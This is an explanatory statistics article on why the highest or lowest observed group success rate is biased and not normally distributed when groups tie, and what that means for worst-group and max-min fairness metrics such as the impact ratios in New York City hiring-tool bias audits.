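# Why the highest observed group success rate is biased and not normally distributed, and what this means for worst-group fairness metrics

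## What does a fairness report estimate when it picks out the highest or lowest group?

Organisations that use software to screen job applicants, match faces or diagnose illness often check whether it works equally well for different groups of people. A fairness metric summarises that check in one number. Many such metrics start with a rate for each group, such as the share of its applicants who pass a screening, and then keep only the highest rate, the lowest rate, or a comparison of the two. Because the rates come from limited samples, chance moves each of them up or down a little. Chance therefore affects a metric based on the highest or lowest rate in a way that it does not affect a single group's rate, and under some conditions this difference persists even in very large samples.

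Hiring offers a concrete case. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year. PwC's *independent bias audit* (2026) is one such report. The accounting and consulting firm gave an outside auditor its records of applications from June 2025 to April 2026, and the part on race and ethnicity has five groups:

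| Group | Selection rate | Passed | Applications | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 86.22% | 3,410 | 3,955 | 1.00 |
| White | 86.17% | 21,081 | 24,464 | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 83.21% | 5,450 | 6,550 | 0.97 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 80.27% | 5,357 | 6,674 | 0.93 |
| Asian | 70.27% | 29,312 | 41,715 | 0.81 |

The last column divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 of these audits, gives an example: if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The most noticeable number in PwC's table is the lowest impact ratio, 0.81, which compares Asian applicants with applicants of two or more races.

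The two highest pass rates in that comparison were very close. If 3,408 applicants of two or more races had passed instead of 3,410, White applicants would have had the highest rate. The lowest ratio would have risen from 0.8150 to 0.8154, enough to change the printed 0.81 to 0.82. This difference is too small to matter, but the observed pass rates determined which group the others were compared with.

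### True rates, observed rates and two meanings of bias

The table fully describes how these 83,358 applications fared. But an employer or regulator wants to know how a tool treats applicants in general, including those who have yet to apply, and for that purpose the table is a sample. PwC, for example, had not yet deployed the tool at the time of the audit.

Each group has a true rate $s$, the probability that a member of the group succeeds. We cannot observe $s$ directly, but we can calculate the observed rate $\hat p$, the share of the group's members in the sample who succeeded. A second batch of applicants with the same true rate would almost certainly give a slightly different observed rate.

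New York's law uses "bias" to mean unfairness, where a tool treats some groups worse than others. In statistics, bias is the average of an estimate over repeated samples minus the true value. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call the first "performance disparities" to distinguish it from the second. Either can occur without the other. If a tool passes half of one group and a tenth of another, it treats them very unequally, yet each group's observed rate is free of statistical bias. A fairness metric can also show a disparity on average when the tool's true rates are identical for every group.

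### Three metrics made from the extremes

Suppose there are $G$ groups, numbered $g = 1, \dots, G$. The sample maximum is the highest observed rate, $\max_g \hat p_g$, and the sample minimum is the lowest, $\min_g \hat p_g$. Three common metrics can be computed from these two values alone.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is computed by measuring accuracy on each group and taking the minimum, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains. Researchers prefer it to an average because rare groups barely affect an average. A model can score well overall and still fail most members of a small group, and worst-group accuracy reveals that failure, as *ProME* (2026) notes. Researchers also use the metric to choose between versions of a model, keeping the one with the highest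 worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

The max-min gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, and the min-max ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. Fairlearn, an open-source library for fairness assessment, computes both. A gap of 0 or a ratio of 1 means the groups have equal rates, which Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* calls "parity". In a toy example from Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, with 18 people in three groups, a classifier correctly identifies 50%, 60% and 40% of the positive cases in each group. The gap is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.67. For PwC's five groups, the gap is 16 percentage points and the ratio is the 0.81 already mentioned.

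Each metric has a true version, with the true rates $s_g$ in the formula. Since those are unknown, analysts put the observed rates in their place, which makes the result a plug-in estimator:

$$\frac{\min_g \hat p_g}{\max_g \hat p_g} \quad \text{as an estimate of} \quad \frac{\min_g s_g}{\max_g s_g}.$$

PwC's 86.22% can serve as an estimate of the pass rate for applicants of two or more races. When used as the denominator of the impact ratio, it serves as an estimate of the highest true pass rate among the five groups, whichever group has it. The same figure can be a sound estimate of one of these quantities and a biased estimate of the other.

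### "Success" can be a failure

A "success" is whatever outcome is being counted, good or bad. Lum and colleagues use one model for many metrics, in which the number of successes in group $g$ follows a binomial distribution. This is the distribution of the number of heads in $n_g$ independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $s_g$. The meaning of $n_g$ depends on the metric. For hiring, it is the number of applicants, and for accuracy, the number of people the model classifies. For a false positive rate, it is the number of people who truly lack the condition, and a "success" is a false alarm.

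Face recognition has metrics of this last sort. *FRTE Demographics*, a set of tables from the US standards institute NIST, reports how often algorithms wrongly match photographs of two different people. For each algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest false match rates across combinations of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, along with the ratio of the highest to the lowest. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applies the same gap and ratio to AI models that process both images and text. In these cases the worst-off group is the one with the highest rate, and the ratio is the inverse of the min-max ratio. This inverse ratio becomes unstable as the lowest rate approaches zero, because dividing by a tiny number can make the result enormous.

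Accuracy and error rates also show why the maximum and the minimum do not need separate theories. The lowest accuracy is 1 minus the highest error rate. PwC's lowest pass rate of 70.27% is likewise a highest rejection rate of 29.73%. In general,

$$\min_g \hat p_g = -\max_g(-\hat p_g),$$

so the minimum is the maximum with its sign reversed. If the highest observed error rate is too high by two points on average, the lowest observed accuracy is too low by exactly two points. Any result about one extreme carries over to the other in mirror image.

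### How one group's rate behaves

Before turning to the extremes, it helps to see how well things work for a single group that an analyst has chosen in advance. The observed rate has no statistical bias: its average over repeated samples is $s$. The typical size of its sampling error is the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

for a group of $n$ people. Take a group of 500 with a true rate of 0.1. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 500} \approx 0.013$, so an observed rate of 0.09 or 0.11 would be unremarkable. To halve the standard error, one needs four times as many people.

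The central limit theorem also describes the shape of the error's distribution. It applies to any average of independent observations from the same distribution, if the variance is finite and above zero (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). For a rate, it implies that the distribution of $\sqrt{n}(\hat p - s)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s(1-s)$ as $n$ grows. In the example, about 95% of samples will have an observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which is between 0.074 and 0.126, or roughly 37 to 63 successes.

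An ordinary 95% confidence interval starts from the observed rate instead of the true one. The analyst estimates the standard error by putting $\hat p$ in place of $s$, and reports $\hat p \pm 1.96$ standard errors. If 56 of the 500 people succeed, the observed rate is 0.112 and the interval runs from 0.084 to 0.140, which contains the true 0.1. Another sample would give another interval, and over many samples about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually do. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes this long run of intervals, not any single interval.

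Confidence intervals reach their stated coverage only under certain conditions, including a large enough sample. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 92.5% of the time. In a very small group, everyone may succeed, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that is a single point. Fairness audits can include groups this small. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the rule that sets out what the audits must contain, includes an example in which two groups share the top rate of 75% and one of them has four members.

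More data fixes that problem. But the method also assumes that nobody used the results to decide which results to present, as Greenland and colleagues describe, and more data does not help when that assumption is violated. A report violates it by singling out the group with the highest observed rate. For PwC's top group, applicants of two or more races, the ordinary interval runs from 85.1% to 87.3%. Those limits would be reasonable for that group's rate if someone had picked the group beforehand. They need a separate justification as limits for the highest true rate among the five groups.

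### The trouble with ties

Rajkumar (2022), in *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators*, a set of notes written at LinkedIn, takes up this problem for the min-max ratio. The motivating case is a job site that wants to compare how often applications from different groups succeed. There are $G$ groups, and each application in the data comes from group $g$ with some fixed probability. It then succeeds with probability $s_g$ or fails. The data consist of $N$ applications in all, and the metric is the lowest observed success rate divided by the highest. (Rajkumar calls this ratio "Demographic Parity", a name that other writers use for the state in which all groups have equal selection rates.)

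In this setting, the central limit theorem applies to all $G$ observed rates jointly. Each is nearly normal around its own true rate, and the errors of different groups are independent in the limit. If one group's true rate is clearly the highest, the largest observed rate is also nearly normal around that true rate. For example, with true rates of 10% and 5% and thousands of people in each group, the first group has the higher observed rate in practically every sample, so the sample maximum is practically always that group's observed rate.

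This reasoning fails when two groups tie for the highest true rate. The maximum is then the observed rate of whichever group had the luckier sample. Rajkumar proves that, for two equally large groups with the same true rate, the sample maximum is too high on average and is not normally distributed, however large the sample. More data shrink the excess and the standard error in the same proportion, so the excess never becomes small relative to the ordinary margin of error.

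The problem arises because the maximum has no derivative where groups tie for the highest rate. When one group is clearly highest, the maximum changes smoothly with that group's rate. At a tie, a small change in the rates can change which group determines the maximum. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), a paper on dividing training data among groups, faces the same problem when it uses the gradient of worst-group accuracy to improve that accuracy. The method works only while the same group stays worst.

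A near tie between true rates is enough to cause this difficulty, though two real groups will rarely have exactly equal rates. Rajkumar notes that it arises whenever two true rates are close given the sample size, which in practice means within a few standard errors. The top two groups in PwC's audit fit that description. Their observed rates differ by 0.05 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points. The lowest group in the same table is clear, because the rate for Asian applicants is ten points below the next lowest. A metric that uses both the highest and lowest rates can therefore combine one that behaves like an ordinary rate with one that does not.

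Ties matter because fairness metrics treat equality between groups as the goal. Lum and colleagues describe these metrics as measuring how far a model is from an "ideal state" of equal performance for every group, in which all groups tie. The closer a model comes to that state, the less the usual statistics apply to the metric meant to confirm it. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer who mistakes a chance difference for a real one may retrain a model that already treats the groups alike and make it less useful for all of them.

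## Why is the highest observed rate too high on average?

To see the effect in a small example, take two groups, A and B, with two people in each and a true rate of 1/2 in both. Each person's outcome is like a fair coin toss, and four tosses can land in 16 equally likely ways. The table gives the sample maximum for each combination of results, with the number of ways to get it in brackets.

| | B: nobody succeeds | B: one succeeds | B: both succeed |
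|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody succeeds | 0 (1 way) | 0.5 (2 ways) | 1 (1 way) |
| A: one succeeds | 0.5 (2 ways) | 0.5 (4 ways) | 1 (2 ways) |
| A: both succeed | 1 (1 way) | 1 (2 ways) | 1 (1 way) |

The sample maximum is 0 in one of the 16 cases, 0.5 in eight and 1 in seven. Its average is

$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 8 \times 0.5 + 7 \times 1}{16} = \frac{11}{16} = 0.6875.$$

The highest true rate is 0.5, so the sample maximum has a statistical bias of 0.1875. The sample minimum is 1 in one case, 0.5 in eight and 0 in seven, so it averages 0.3125, which is too low by the same amount.

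Each group's observed rate averages exactly 0.5. The excess comes from switching between the groups. Suppose an analyst starts with A's rate, which has no bias, but reports B's rate instead whenever B did better. Switching never lowers the reported rate. B does better in five of the 16 cases, by 0.5 in four of them and by 1 in the other. Those switches add a total of 3, which averaged over the 16 cases gives the entire bias of 0.1875.

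### The general argument

The same reasoning works for any number of groups. Let group $j$ be the one with the highest true rate, or any one of them if several tie. The sample maximum is at least $\hat p_j$ in every sample, because group $j$ is one of the groups in the comparison. On average, $\hat p_j$ equals $s_j$, the highest true rate. Writing $E$ for the average over repeated samples,

$$E\left[\max_g \hat p_g\right] = \max_g s_g + E\left[\max_g \hat p_g - \hat p_j\right].$$

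The last term is the average amount by which the highest observed rate exceeds group $j$'s observed rate. It cannot be negative, and it is positive if another group ever has a higher observed rate than $j$. This argument requires only that each observed rate be right on average, so the groups can differ in size and their errors can be correlated.

Statisticians usually reach the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality, as Rajkumar does for group success rates and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, do for the results of randomised experiments. The inequality concerns convex functions, whose value at the average of two points is never more than the average of their values at those points. The maximum is convex. Suppose the two groups' observed rates are (1, 0) in one sample and (0, 1) in the next. The maximum is 1 both times. But if we average the two samples first, we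 get (0.5, 0.5), and the maximum of that is only 0.5. Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to a whole distribution:

$$E\left[\max_g \hat p_g\right] \ge \max_g E[\hat p_g] = \max_g s_g.$$

For the minimum, which is concave, the inequality points the other way.

### Bias without a tie

In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013), van Hasselt gives the exact condition for the bias to vanish. His Theorem 1 covers any set of unbiased estimates. It establishes that their maximum is, on average, at least the highest true value, and that the two are equal if and only if every truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate. Sharing the top place counts. (The paper also uses the two-by-two example above and gives the average maximum as 21/32. The full count gives 22/32.)

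Observed success rates almost never meet this condition. If the best group's true rate is below 1, there is some chance that none of its sampled members succeed. Any other group with a true rate above 0 has some chance of at least one success. If the groups' outcomes are independent, both can happen in the same sample, and the other group then has a higher observed rate than the best group. The bias is therefore above zero unless the highest true rate is exactly 1 or all the other true rates are exactly 0.

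This means that a tie is not required. Suppose that in the example A's true rate is still 1/2 but B's is only 1/4. B can now beat A in three ways:

- Nobody in A succeeds and one person in B does. The probability is 6/64, and B leads by 0.5.
- Nobody in A succeeds and both people in B do. The probability is 1/64, and B leads by 1.
- One person in A succeeds and both people in B do. The probability is 2/64, and B leads by 0.5.

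Multiplying each lead by its probability and adding the results gives 5/64, or about 0.078. The highest true rate is still 0.5, so the sample maximum now averages about 0.578. The bias has fallen by more than half.

The size of the bias depends on how often another group's observed rate exceeds that of the group with the highest true rate, and by how much. With larger groups and a clear gap between the true rates, the bias becomes negligible. For true rates of 10% and 5% and 1,000 people in each group, it is positive but less than a millionth, which is too small to detect in an audit.

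### Too high compared with what?

Once the true rates differ, "too high" can mean two things. The sample maximum can be too high as an estimate of the highest true rate, or too high as an estimate of the true rate of the group that happened to come out on top. Berman and colleagues separate these errors for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. Their definitions carry over directly to groups. Write $\hat g$ for the group with the highest observed rate. Then

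$$\text{global error} = \max_g \hat p_g - \max_g s_g,$$

$$\text{selective error} = \max_g \hat p_g - s_{\hat g}.$$

A third quantity connects them. Regret is the highest true rate minus the true rate of the group selected. It is zero if the selection was right and positive if it was wrong. When we subtract the global error from the selective error, the sample maximum cancels, which leaves

$$\text{selective error} - \text{global error} = \max_g s_g - s_{\hat g} = \text{regret}.$$

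This identity holds in every sample as well as on average. Suppose two groups of 500 people each have true rates of 10% and 8%, but in one sample the first group has 46 successes (9.2%) and the second has 52 (10.4%). The sample maximum, 10.4%, is 0.4 percentage points above the highest true rate and 2.4 points above the true rate of the group it belongs to. The 2-point difference is the regret.

The next table shows averages over repeated samples from two groups of 500 people each. The higher true rate is always 10%. The errors are in percentage points and use the normal approximation. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

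| Other group's true rate | Chance that it comes out on top | Global error | Regret | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 29.5% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 8% | 13.4% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 7% | 4.4% | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

With two groups, the average regret is the gap between the true rates multiplied by the chance of selecting the wrong group, as Berman and colleagues note. When the true rates are tied, neither group is wrong, so regret is zero and the global and selective errors are equal. As the gap widens, the global error shrinks faster. At a gap of two points, it is about a sixth of its size at the tie, while the selective error is still about half. A group with a lower true rate needs more luck to have the highest observed rate, so when it does, its observed rate is further above its true rate.

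The global error matters when the highest rate is the denominator of a min-max ratio. If someone instead picks a group because it had the highest rate and reads that rate as the group's pass rate, the selective error matters. An example is reading PwC's top figure as the pass rate for applicants of two or more races.

The selective error can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a developer picks the group with the lowest measured accuracy, retrains the model to help that group, and tests it on new people. The group's first score was probably low partly by chance, since the developer picked the group for its low score. Its measured accuracy will therefore rise on average even if the retraining did nothing.

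### One effect, several names

People in different fields have found this bias again and again, usually because something they had selected went on to disappoint them.

The winner's curse is the oldest of the common names for this bias. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Oil companies were bidding for drilling rights on the same land. If the rights are worth the same to every bidder and the companies' estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it has probably overestimated. In the terms used here, this is a full tie, because every company is estimating the same true value. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, modeled the engineers' hypothesis mathematically and found that it held more generally than they had proposed.

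The highest of many guesses can be too high even when the typical guess is too low. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006. An analyst estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, which on average turns out worse than expected. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected *The Optimizer's Curse*, replacing its simulated results for three options with evenly spaced true values because of an error in the simulation. For options one standard error apart, the corrected average disappointment was 0.54 standard errors, more than twice the original 0.22. They did not say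 what the error was, but the original figures are close to the global error, while disappointment is by definition the selective error. The difference of 0.32 is the average regret.

Andrew Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently found the same bias and published it in a 2007 paper on decision trees. In *The optimizer’s curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate can be sensible. The mistake is to expect that option to do as well as its estimate.

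The same bias occurs in machine learning. Van Hasselt cites a 2006 test in which Varma and Simon tried many settings of a classifier on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%. Using the lowest observed error rate as the estimate gave 41.7%. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the bias is usually called maximization bias. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, treat it and the optimizer's curse as the same thing.

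The most extreme figures come from a simulated roulette table in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), where almost every kind of one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of learning from experience, one version of the standard algorithm, Q-learning, still valued every bet at more than $20. The error grew so large because Q-learning uses the highest of its current estimates to calculate the next ones, so each overestimate feeds into later estimates. A fairness metric takes the maximum only once, so its bias does not build up this way.

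## What distribution does the highest observed rate follow when the true rates are equal?

The average error shows where the sample maximum tends to fall, but not how much it varies. For a single group's rate, the normal curve describes both. When groups tie for the highest true rate, the sample maximum follows a different curve, which has a simple formula if the groups are equally large.

### Two groups of equal size

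Rajkumar derives the distribution of the highest observed rate for the simplest case of equal true rates in Proposition 1. Two groups have the same true rate $s$ and $n$ people each, so the total sample is $N = 2n$.

The sample maximum is at most $x$ exactly when both observed rates are at most $x$. The two samples are independent, so the probabilities multiply. If $F_n(x)$ is the probability that one group's observed rate is at most $x$, then

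$$P\left(\max_g \hat p_g \le x\right) = F_n(x)^2.$$

The formula is exact for groups of any size. With two people per group and a true rate of 1/2, a group's observed rate is at most 0.5 with probability 3/4. For two groups, the formula therefore gives a probability of (3/4)² = 9/16 that the highest observed rate is at most 0.5, which matches the nine cases out of 16 in the earlier table.

The central limit theorem then applies to each factor. It gives $\sqrt{n}(\hat p_g - s)$ a limiting variance of $s(1-s)$, but Rajkumar scales the error by the total sample size instead. Since $N = 2n$, this doubles the variance, to $2s(1-s)$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, is at most $z$. As the sample grows,

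$$F_n\left(s + \frac{x}{\sqrt N}\right) \to \Phi\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{2s(1-s)}}\right).$$

Squaring both sides gives the proposition:

$$P\left(\sqrt{N}\left(\max_g \hat p_g - s\right) \le x\right) \to \Phi\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{2s(1-s)}}\right)^2.$$

The probability that the sample maximum is at most $z$ standard errors above $s$ approaches $\Phi(z)^2$, where the standard error is that of a single group's rate. $\Phi(z)^2$ is the distribution function of the larger of two independent standard normal variables.

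The larger of two observed rates equals their average plus half the distance between them. Berman and colleagues also use this identity to find the mean of the maximum. The average of the two rates has no bias, so the bias of the maximum is half the average distance between them. The difference between two independent standard normal variables is normal with variance 2, and its average absolute size is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$. The bias is half of that, $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.564 standard errors.

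The median is the value of $z$ at which $\Phi(z)^2 = 1/2$, about 0.545. This differs from the mean, so the distribution cannot be normal, because a normal distribution's mean and median are equal.

### The centre is further off than the shape

The next table compares three distributions of the error, measured in standard errors of one group's rate. The last column is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the middle column. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is 0 for any symmetric distribution and 2 for the exponential distribution.

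| | One group, chosen in advance | Higher of two tied groups | Normal curve with matching mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Median | 0 | 0.545 | 0.564 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Chance of falling below the true rate | 50% | 25% | 24.7% |
| Middle 95% of samples | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.00 to 2.24 | −1.05 to 2.18 |

The cumulative probabilities in the second and third columns never differ by more than about one percentage point. The first column is far off, mainly because its centre is wrong. For two groups of 500 people, each with a true rate of 10%, the middle 95% of values for the higher observed rate run from about 8.7% to 13.0%, compared with 7.4% to 12.6% for a single group's observed rate.

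Engineers rely on this similarity. *Modelling resource contention in multi-robot task allocation problems with uncertain timing* (2016) approximates the maximum of two normal variables as a normal variable with the correct mean and variance. An analyst who centres a normal curve on the true rate gets the mean of the highest observed rate wrong, which is a more serious error than assuming a normal shape.

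The limit is also a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that leans to one side by an amount set by a parameter. *A Generalization of the Skew-Normal Distribution* (Mameli and Musio, 2011) lists $\Phi(z)^2$ as the distribution function when that parameter is 1. The square of a variable with any skew-normal distribution in this family has the same distribution as the square of a standard normal variable. So in the limit, if we ignore the sign of the error, the higher of two observed rates is as accurate as a single group's rate when the true rates are equal.

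For example, a single group's observed rate and the higher of two groups' observed rates both miss the true rate by more than 1.96 standard errors in 5% of large samples. The single group's misses are evenly split between too high and too low, but the maximum is too high by that much in 4.94% of samples and too low in only 0.06%. The two have the same mean squared error, but about a third of the maximum's error ($1/\pi$, or 32%) comes from bias.

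### More than two groups

With $G$ equally large groups and one shared true rate, the same argument gives $F_n(x)^G$ in place of the square. In the limit,

$$P\left(\frac{\max_g \hat p_g - s}{\mathrm{SE}} \le z\right) \to \Phi(z)^G.$$

The error in the highest observed rate has approximately the same distribution as the largest of $G$ independent standard normal variables, multiplied by the standard error of a single group's rate. In Rajkumar's scaling, where each group has $N/G$ people, the limiting distribution function is $\Phi\left(x/\sqrt{Gs(1-s)}\right)^G$.

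Setting $z = 0$ gives the chance that the highest observed rate falls below the true rate. This requires all $G$ observed rates to fall below it, and in large samples each does so with probability 1/2, so the chance is $2^{-G}$. With five tied groups it is 1 in 32, and with ten it is less than 1 in 1,000. The highest rate in a ten-group report is therefore almost certainly too high if the groups' true rates are equal.

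Real counts are whole numbers, so the limit is slightly off in moderate samples. With two groups of 500 and a true rate of 10%, the highest observed rate is below 10% in about 23% of samples and exactly 10% in about 6%. The limit of 25% lies between the 23% chance of being below the true rate and the 29% chance of being at or below it.

The density of the limit is

$$G\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{G-1},$$

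where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Any of the $G$ groups can be the one with error $z$, and the other $G-1$ must then have smaller errors. Mameli and Musio note that this density also belongs to an extension of the skew-normal family. Adding groups makes the curve more lopsided. Its skewness is 0.14 for two groups and 0.30 for five, while its mean rises from 0.56 to 1.16 standard errors, so the centre remains the larger problem.

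### Does more data remove the bias?

Rajkumar's proposition that the sample maximum is not "asymptotically unbiased" is true for only one of the phrase's two meanings in statistics.

In percentage points, the bias does vanish. The maximum of several rates cannot be off by more than the largest error among them:

$$\left|\max_g \hat p_g - \max_g s_g\right| \le \max_g \left|\hat p_g - s_g\right|.$$

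Every error on the right shrinks to zero as the groups grow, so the sample maximum converges to the highest true rate, which makes it a consistent estimator. With enough data, a company can estimate that rate as precisely as it likes, even if several groups tie for it.

As the groups grow, the bias shrinks in proportion to the standard error of each group's rate. For two groups of 500 people each with the same true rate of 10%, the bias is 0.76 percentage points and the standard error is 1.34. With 50,000 people in each group, the figures are 0.076 and 0.134. The bias is 0.564 standard errors in both cases.

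The proposition shows that the distribution converges, but this claim about averages also requires the averages to converge. They do, because each group's error has a variance of exactly 1 in standard-error units, whatever the sample size, which limits how much rare, extreme values can contribute to the average. Without such a limit, those values could keep the average from converging even when the distribution does.

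Unlike the highest observed rate when the true rates are equal, most biased estimators have a bias that shrinks relative to their standard error as the sample grows. Suppose an analyst squares a group's observed rate to estimate $s^2$, the chance that two random members of the group both succeed. Squaring is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this estimate is also too high on average. Its bias is $s(1-s)/n$, and its standard error is about $2s\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. With 500 people and a true rate of 10%, the bias is 6.7% of the standard error. With 50,000 people it is 0.67%, which is small enough to ignore safely.

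### Why the usual method fails at a tie

Unlike taking a maximum, squaring is smooth, so a small enough piece of its curve is nearly straight. As the samples grow, the observed rates concentrate in an ever smaller region around the true rates, and squaring becomes closer to linear over that region.

The delta method is a standard tool based on this idea. Near the true rates, a smooth function of the observed rates is almost a linear function of their errors. In large samples the errors are jointly normal, and a linear function of jointly normal variables is also normal. The analyst only needs the function's slopes to find the variance.

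The maximum is not differentiable at a tie. If one group's rate is fixed at 10% and the other's rises from 8% to 12%, the maximum stays at 10% until the second rate reaches 10%, then rises with it. Its graph has a kink at the tie, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. Unlike a smooth curve, the graph does not look straighter around that point when magnified.

The slopes do exist if we fix a direction first. Start from the true rates $s = (s_1, \dots, s_G)$ and change them by a small multiple $t$ of $d = (d_1, \dots, d_G)$. For a function $\phi$, the directional derivative is

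$$\phi'_s(d) = \lim_{t \downarrow 0} \frac{\phi(s + td) - \phi(s)}{t}.$$

The arrow means that $t$ approaches zero from above, so we only move forward along $d$. If $\phi$ is the maximum and both groups have the true rate $s_0$, the numerator is $\max(s_0 + td_1,\, s_0 + td_2) - s_0$. That equals $t\max(d_1, d_2)$, so the derivative is $\max(d_1, d_2)$. For any number of groups, let $T$ be the set that share the highest true rate. Then

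$$\phi'_s(d) = \max_{g \in T} d_g.$$

Groups outside $T$ drop out, since a small enough change cannot bring them to the top.

This derivative is not linear. With two tied groups, it equals 1 in the direction $(1, -1)$ and also in the opposite direction, $(-1, 1)$, where a linear function would give $-1$. The maximum rises whichever group's observed rate happens to exceed the shared true rate. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) shows that a directional derivative is an ordinary derivative exactly when it is linear.

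Their Theorem 2.1 extends the delta method to functions of this kind. Suppose $\hat\theta_n$ estimates $\theta_0$, and that for some sequence of numbers $r_n$ growing to infinity, $r_n(\hat\theta_n - \theta_0)$ converges in distribution to a random variable $\mathbb{G}_0$. If $\phi$ has a suitable directional derivative at $\theta_0$, then

$$r_n\left(\phi(\hat\theta_n) - \phi(\theta_0)\right) \to \phi'_{\theta_0}(\mathbb{G}_0)$$

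in distribution. In words, take the limiting errors of the estimates and put them through the directional derivative. For observed rates, $\theta_0$ is the list of true rates, $r_n$ is $\sqrt{N}$ and $\mathbb{G}_0$ is a list of independent normal errors. The theorem then says that the error of the sample maximum behaves like the largest of the tied groups' errors. For two equal groups, this is Rajkumar's proposition again.

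Fang and Santos credit the core of the theorem to Shapiro (1991) and Dümbgen (1993), who found it independently. "Suitable" means that the limit must stay the same if the direction shifts slightly as $t$ shrinks, a condition named after Jacques Hadamard. The condition is needed because every new sample sends the errors in a slightly different direction. Cárcamo, Cuevas and Rodríguez (2019), in *Directional differentiability for supremum-type functionals*, note that it holds whenever a function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. The inequality in the previous section on consistency shows that the maximum is such a function. Cárcamo and colleagues also cover the minimum and the difference between the maximum and minimum, so the same theorem applies to worst-group accuracy and the max-min gap.

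The extended theorem gives the correct limit, but that limit is not normal because the derivative is not linear. This nonlinearity also makes the ordinary bootstrap fail.

### One clear leader, partial ties and unequal groups

If a single group $j$ has the highest true rate, the set $T$ contains only $j$. The directional derivative is then $d_j$, which is linear, so the usual delta method works. The sample maximum has the same limiting distribution as group $j$'s own observed rate, and its bias, measured in standard errors, goes to zero. Berman and colleagues reach this result without derivatives, using the fact that group $j$ almost always has the highest observed rate in large samples.

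Rajkumar simulated the min-max ratio in 100,000 samples of a million applications each. The ratio followed a normal curve when the true rates were 10% and 5%, but its distribution was sharply skewed to the left when both were 10%.

When only some groups tie for the highest true rate, the limiting distribution of the highest observed rate depends only on those groups. Suppose three groups have true rates of 10%, 10% and 5%. As the sample sizes grow, the third group's chance of having the highest observed rate approaches zero, so the maximum behaves as if there were only two groups. The number of groups tied at the top may be much smaller than the number of groups reported.

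Groups also differ in size. Let $w_g$ be the share of the sample that comes from group $g$. The scaled error $\sqrt{N}(\hat p_g - s)$ then has a limiting variance of $s(1-s)/w_g$, so small groups have larger errors. Independence still lets us multiply, but the factors are no longer equal:

$$P\left(\sqrt{N}\left(\max_g \hat p_g - s\right) \le x\right) \to \prod_{g \in T} \Phi\left(x\sqrt{\frac{w_g}{s(1-s)}}\right).$$

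At $x = 0$ every factor is still 1/2, so when $k$ groups tie for the highest true rate, the sample maximum falls below that rate with probability $2^{-k}$, regardless of the groups' sizes.

The shape of the distribution depends on the group sizes. The two highest rates in PwC's audit came from 3,955 applicants of two or more races and 24,464 White applicants, with standard errors of about 0.55 and 0.22 percentage points. If the two groups had the same true rate, the sample maximum would be too high by 0.24 points on average, and its skewness would be about 0.92, compared with 0.14 for two groups of equal size. The smaller group's rate varies two and a half times as much, so it produces nearly all of the very high maxima. Very low maxima are rare because the maximum can't fall below the larger group's rate, which varies little. A normal curve with the same mean and spread therefore fits much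 less well than it does for groups of equal size.

### Near ties

If the top two true rates are equal, the bias of the highest observed rate approaches a fixed number of standard errors as the samples grow. If they differ at all, even by a thousandth of a percentage point, the bias, measured in standard errors, goes to zero and the limiting distribution is normal.

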